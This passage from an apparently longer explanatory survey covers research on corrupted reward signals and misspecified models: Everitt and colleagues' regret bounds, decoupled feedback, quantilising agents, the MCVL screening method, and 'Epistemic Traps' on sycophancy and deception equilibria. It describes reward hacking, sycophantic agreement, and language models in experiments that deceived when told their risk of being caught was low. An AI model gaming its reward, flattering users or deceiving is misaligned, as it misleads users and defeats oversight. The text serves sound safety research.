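| The test confirms it | B pays 0.1, but a faulty sensor shows 0.9 | The false chance, 0.9 | No, and it can create the error |
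| Every model shares it | No model has the right chances for both A and B | The real chances, which no model fits | Only in some cases |

### When the reward signal is wrong

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) formalized the problem of false reward signals. One of its examples is an agent in a boat-racing game that circled a lagoon, hitting the same targets for points, and lost every race. Another is a house robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and shows the maximum reward.

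A corrupt reward Markov decision process has finite sets of states and actions, and a true reward between 0 and 1 for each state. A corruption function maps each state and its true reward to the reward the agent observes. The agent never sees the true reward, but its regret is measured in true reward.

Suppose the robot can stay in the kitchen, where the true reward is 0.5 and the sensor shows 0.5, or in the shower, where the true reward is 0 and the sensor shows 1. The robot's first visit to the shower eliminates the model in which the shower is worth 0 and the sensor works, although that model has the right reward. In the two remaining models, either the shower is worth 1 and the sensor works, or the shower is worth 0 and the sensor is broken. Both predict a reading of 1, so further visits never change the odds between them. A robot that considers working sensors much more likely than broken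 ones will stay in the shower.

Everitt and colleagues prove that no policy can solve this problem in general. If the class contains every possible reward function and every possible corruption function, then

worst-case regret of any policy ≥ ½ × worst-case regret of the worst policy

The proof pairs each world with a mirror world, where a true reward of r becomes 1 − r and the corruption function changes so that all the readings stay the same. An agent can't distinguish the two worlds, so it behaves identically in both, and its total true rewards over t steps in the two worlds add up to t. Let M and m be the most and the least that any policy can earn in the original world. The most that any policy can earn in the mirror world is t − m, so the agent's two regrets add up to M + (t − m) − t = M − m, and at least one of them is at least (M − m)/2. This holds for every exploration rule, because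 the proof assumes nothing about the agent's policy.

Limits on corruption that seem realistic may not be enough to prevent high regret. Everitt and colleagues next assume that at most a fixed number of states are corrupt, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that good states are plentiful. They consider one Bayesian agent that maximises the reward it expects to observe and another that treats observed reward only as evidence about true reward. Even with just two corrupt states, both agents have an average regret of 1 − 1/n per step in some classes of environments, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt, so the regret is 0.99 when n is 100.

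The agent that treats readings as evidence fails because it must still prefer some state after seeing all the readings. The class contains another world with the same readings, in which that state has the lowest true reward and the state with the lowest reading has the highest true reward. The agent has already visited every state, so more exploration would only repeat the readings.

### Evidence about a state from somewhere else

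According to Everitt and colleagues, the difficulty arises because an ordinary reinforcement learning agent learns a state's reward only while it is in that state. A broken sensor in the shower is then the agent's only source of information about the reward there. In the alternative, which they call decoupled reinforcement learning, an agent in one state can also learn about the rewards of other states.

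If a person in the kitchen tells the robot that the shower is worth 0, the robot has one report of 0 and one of 1. It can tell which is correct if its designers have ensured that nothing corrupts information in the kitchen. Without such a safe state, it needs reports from more states. If at most q states are corrupt, the majority of reports from more than 2q states is always correct, so for q = 1 the robot needs reports from at least three states.

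When one of these conditions holds for every state, the agent can learn all the true rewards in finite expected time, and the average regret of the Bayesian agent that seeks true reward falls to zero. Exploration is useful again because the agent has to visit the states from which it can check the others. The proof uses a random walk and gives a very loose bound on the time, about 8 × 10^16 steps for a 5 × 5 grid with five actions.

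Everitt and colleagues think that stories about human values, or careful human evaluations made in a safe laboratory, could realistically meet the conditions. Watching a person act is less reliable, because the person's choice in one state mainly reveals the value of states they can easily reach from it. In their counterexample, the agent misreads the person's actions in one state, gets no evidence about reward from the other state, and stays in the worse state forever. If every source could be consistently corrupt, even decoupled feedback would not help.

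The same need for outside evidence explains why Kosoy's delegating agent requires a mentor who avoids corrupt states, and why successful tampering would strengthen BoMAI's memory-based model.

### Choosing at random among good states

An agent without outside evidence can still reduce its losses by not insisting on the highest reading. The quantilising agent that Everitt and colleagues study visits every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. If good states are plentiful and at most a fraction f of all states are corrupt, setting δ to 1 − √f limits its average regret to

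1 − (1 − √f)²

For f = 0.001 this is about 0.06, whereas the Bayesian agents can lose nearly everything. The corrupt state may have the best reading, but the agent is unlikely to pick it from many states with good readings.

Occasional random actions don't have this effect. In one example, a single action leads to an honest state worth almost 1, and all the others lead to a corrupt state that shows a reward of 1 but is worth 0. An agent that explores by acting at random will nearly always land in the corrupt state. The quantilising agent chooses between states instead of actions, so it picks the honest one half the time.

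Everitt and colleagues tested this on small grids with one corrupt tile, which showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0, and one, two or four goal tiles with a true reward of 0.9. They averaged results over 100 runs of a million steps. With four goal tiles, Q-learning, a standard algorithm that here took a random action 10% of the time, observed an average reward of about 0.92 but received a true reward of only 0.009. The quantilising agent's average true reward was between 0.67 and 0.77, depending on δ, close to the 0.72 expected from choosing at random among the four goal tiles and the corrupt tile.

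With one goal tile, the agent earned only 0.05 to 0.38, and the theorem's recommended value of δ did worst. None of these grids has as many good states as the theorem assumes. The agent also makes its choice only once, so an unlucky run earns almost nothing no matter how long it lasts.

### Refusing to learn from a suspicious reward

In a related problem, the reward is sometimes hidden instead of false, for example because the supervisor who gives it has left. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes an agent that tries an action several times and, if it still can't see the reward, assumes the reward is the lowest possible. The robot in the shower can't use this approach because it sees a reward and has no sign that the reward is false.

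Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, try to stop an agent from learning from false rewards in the first place. Their method, MCVL, doesn't use the 2017 formalism. It draws on a separate line of work in which an agent judges a change to its values by the values it already has. The agent first learns a reward model and estimates of long-term value from data without any false rewards. It then screens each new experience:

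1. If the observed reward is close to the reward model's prediction, the agent learns from the experience as usual.
2. If not, it makes two copies of itself and trains both for the same number of updates, one with the new experience and one without it.
3. It scores the two resulting policies with its current reward model and value estimates. If the copy that used the experience scores lower, the agent discards the experience and restarts the episode.

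In one test, the agent should push a box upwards, but a cell at the bottom of the grid gives a false bonus of 5. A copy of the agent that learns from the bonus keeps returning to that cell and pushes the box down. The current reward model gives the copy's policy a low score, so the agent rejects the bonus.

If the scores are always within ε of the true expected return, MCVL never accepts an experience that makes the resulting policy worse by more than 2ε, and never rejects one that would improve it by more than 2ε. But nothing guarantees that ε is small.

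Opryshko and colleagues tested MCVL on four grid-worlds and three simulated robots, with ten runs of each. The ordinary algorithms learned to exploit the false rewards. MCVL performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward, although training on the robots took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long.

Much of this protection seems to come from the clean starting data. When Opryshko and colleagues froze the reward model after the initial training and removed the screening, the agent still matched the one trained on true rewards in five of the seven tasks. But performance collapsed without screening in a task with a punishment cell that carries no penalty while the supervisor is away. Without initial training on clean data, MCVL did no better than the ordinary algorithm in the box-pushing task.

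In another task, the agent waters tomatoes, and a bucket makes every tomato look watered. MCVL avoided the bucket only when it scored policies with a model that tracked whether the tomatoes were actually watered. This is consistent with Everitt and colleagues' theorem, since the model provided evidence from outside the corrupt state.

MCVL wouldn't necessarily help with the boat race. If the reward model has already learned to assign high reward to the targets in the lagoon, it gives circling a high score. For this reason, Opryshko and colleagues present MCVL as a complement to better reward design.

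MCVL could also undo the benefit of forced exploration. Suppose its reward model contains the error in World 1 and predicts 0.1 for B and 0.5 for A. An exploration rule makes the agent try B, and B yields a high reward. The copy that learns from this reward starts to prefer B, but the current reward model scores B at 0.1, so the agent discards the evidence. Opryshko and colleagues warn more generally that a badly calibrated starting model can entrench bad preferences. A true reward that corrects an under-report can look identical to a false reward from a broken sensor, and MCVL uses its existing reward model to distinguish them.

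### When every available model is wrong

A model class is misspecified if it contains neither the true model nor models arbitrarily close to it. Bayesian updating then tends to favour the models that best fit the agent's data, and the agent's own actions determine those data. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses a concept from the economists Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo to study where this process ends.

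In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, the agent acts optimally according to a wrong model, and none of its other models fits the resulting data better. The agent therefore never sees data that would give it a reason to change its behaviour or its model. Better fit here means a smaller average KL divergence from the truth, weighted by how often the agent takes each action.

Xu and colleagues apply this to sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to agree with users who are wrong. An assistant either agrees with a user's mistake or corrects it, and then gets approval or doesn't. In each of its models, agreement earns approval with probability θ and correction with probability 1 − θ, so the assistant has no model in which both usually earn approval.

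Suppose agreement actually earns approval 60% of the time and correction earns it 90% of the time. If the assistant always agrees, the best-fitting θ is 0.6. The model predicts only 40% approval for corrections, so the assistant keeps agreeing. But if it always corrects mistakes, the best-fitting model predicts 90% approval for corrections and 10% for agreement, so it keeps correcting them. Both habits are equilibria, and the assistant's early experience may determine which one it develops.

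The effect of exploration follows from a formula that Xu and colleagues derive. If the assistant agrees on a share s of steps, the best-fitting value is

θ = 0.6s + 0.1(1 − s)

This is above 0.5 whenever s is above 0.8. If the assistant is forced to correct mistakes on 10% of steps, θ is 0.55 and the assistant still prefers to agree, even though nine in ten of its corrections earn approval. At 25% of steps, θ falls to 0.475 and the assistant switches to preferring corrections. An assistant whose model class allowed a separate chance of approval for each action would need only a modest number of trials to switch. With the misspecified class, exploration must make up more than a fifth of all the data, so exploration that fades to zero can't break an established habit of agreeing.

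When approval is rare for both actions, the assistant may never settle on one. If agreement gets approval 20% of the time and correction 40%, whichever action it has mostly been taking fails more often than it succeeds, so under the models the other must be better. The assistant keeps switching, even though it has plenty of data on both.

According to the main theorem about sycophancy, honesty is the only behaviour that can persist if correction earns approval more than half the time and agreement earns it less than half the time. If the model class contains the true model, correction only needs to earn approval more often than agreement does.

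### Risks the agent can't believe in

Xu and colleagues also model an agent that can either be honest, for a guaranteed reward of 10, or deceive, for a reward of 100 if it succeeds and −100 if it gets caught. Honesty is better if the chance of getting caught is above 45%. The agent's models allow only a limited range of values for this chance.

If the range is 0 to 10%, the agent always deceives, even when the real chance is 90%. It can't believe in a chance above 10%, so it values deception at 80 or more when the real value is −80. More exploration can't help because the agent already tests its belief at every step.

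If the range is 10% to 60%, the agent would learn from deceiving that the risk is too high. The agent can remain honest, but it can also keep believing that deception is fairly safe as long as it doesn't test that belief. Exploration would correct the belief, but it would require some deception. If the range is 90% to 100%, the agent stays honest even when nobody would ever catch it deceiving, and trying deception would not change that.

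Xu and colleagues tested these predictions by having six language models, all released in 2025 or earlier, make repeated choices. Each run lasted 50 steps, and each prompt contained the results of the last ten choices. In the sycophancy test, the models mostly corrected mistakes when correction was the only action rewarded more than half the time. When both actions had high reward rates, the results varied a lot between settings and runs. When both had low reward rates, the models often switched back and forth between them.

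This fits the theory but doesn't show that the models link the two rewards. An agent that drops any action that has recently failed more often than it succeeded would behave much the same way.

The deception test is weaker evidence, because Xu and colleagues instructed the models to hold the beliefs. They told the overconfident version that its risk was below 10% and that it rarely updates this belief, even after failures. This version deceived nearly every time, even when every attempt failed. The pessimistic version almost never deceived, even at zero risk. These results may mostly show that the models follow instructions.

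Xu and colleagues conclude that designers should restrict an agent's possible beliefs so that it can't consider unsafe actions worthwhile. They suggest, for example, a separate component that can't estimate a risk below a set minimum. This would deliberately make the agent undervalue some actions in a way that no trial can correct, so the restriction's usefulness depends on whether the designers choose the right actions and the right minimum.

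### Small errors that reverse a ranking

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) examines whether planning is safe when a model class comes very close to the true model but does not contain it. The paper keeps the reward function fixed and correct, so a model can be wrong only about which states an action leads to. Such a model is exploitable if one policy is better than another in the model but worse in the true environment.

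The main theorem covers any set of policies that contains some randomised policy and all sufficiently small variations of it. On such a set, every wrong model is exploitable unless it ranks all the policies as the true environment does, or all the policies have equal value in either the model or the environment. The proof rests on how small changes to a policy affect its value. If some change raises the value in one model and lowers it in the other, the policies before and after the change are a reversed pair. If no such change exists, the two models must rank all policies identically.

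Restricting the agent to policies within some fixed distance of the best one, or requiring it to act almost deterministically, doesn't avoid the problem. Restricting it to a finite list of policies may, but the paper finds no general conditions that guarantee this.

The theorem is less alarming than the paper's title suggests, because a reversal of any size satisfies it. The model may still identify the best policy and rank two others in the wrong order when they are almost equally good. The results also cover only finite sets of states and actions.

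A second theorem limits how large the reversals can be. Let δ be the largest error in the model's probability for any set of next states, across all states and actions. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, values can be as high as 100. If δ is 0.0001, the model's value for each of two policies can be off by at most about 1. If δ is 0.01, each value could be off by almost 50, because small errors accumulate over a long horizon.

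This δ includes actions the agent never takes, so a deceptive model that is completely wrong about one of them has a δ of 1, which raises the limit to 99. Exploration can lower the limit by testing such actions, but if even the closest model in the class has an error of 0.01 somewhere, the theorem can't guarantee a limit below about 50, however much the agent explores.
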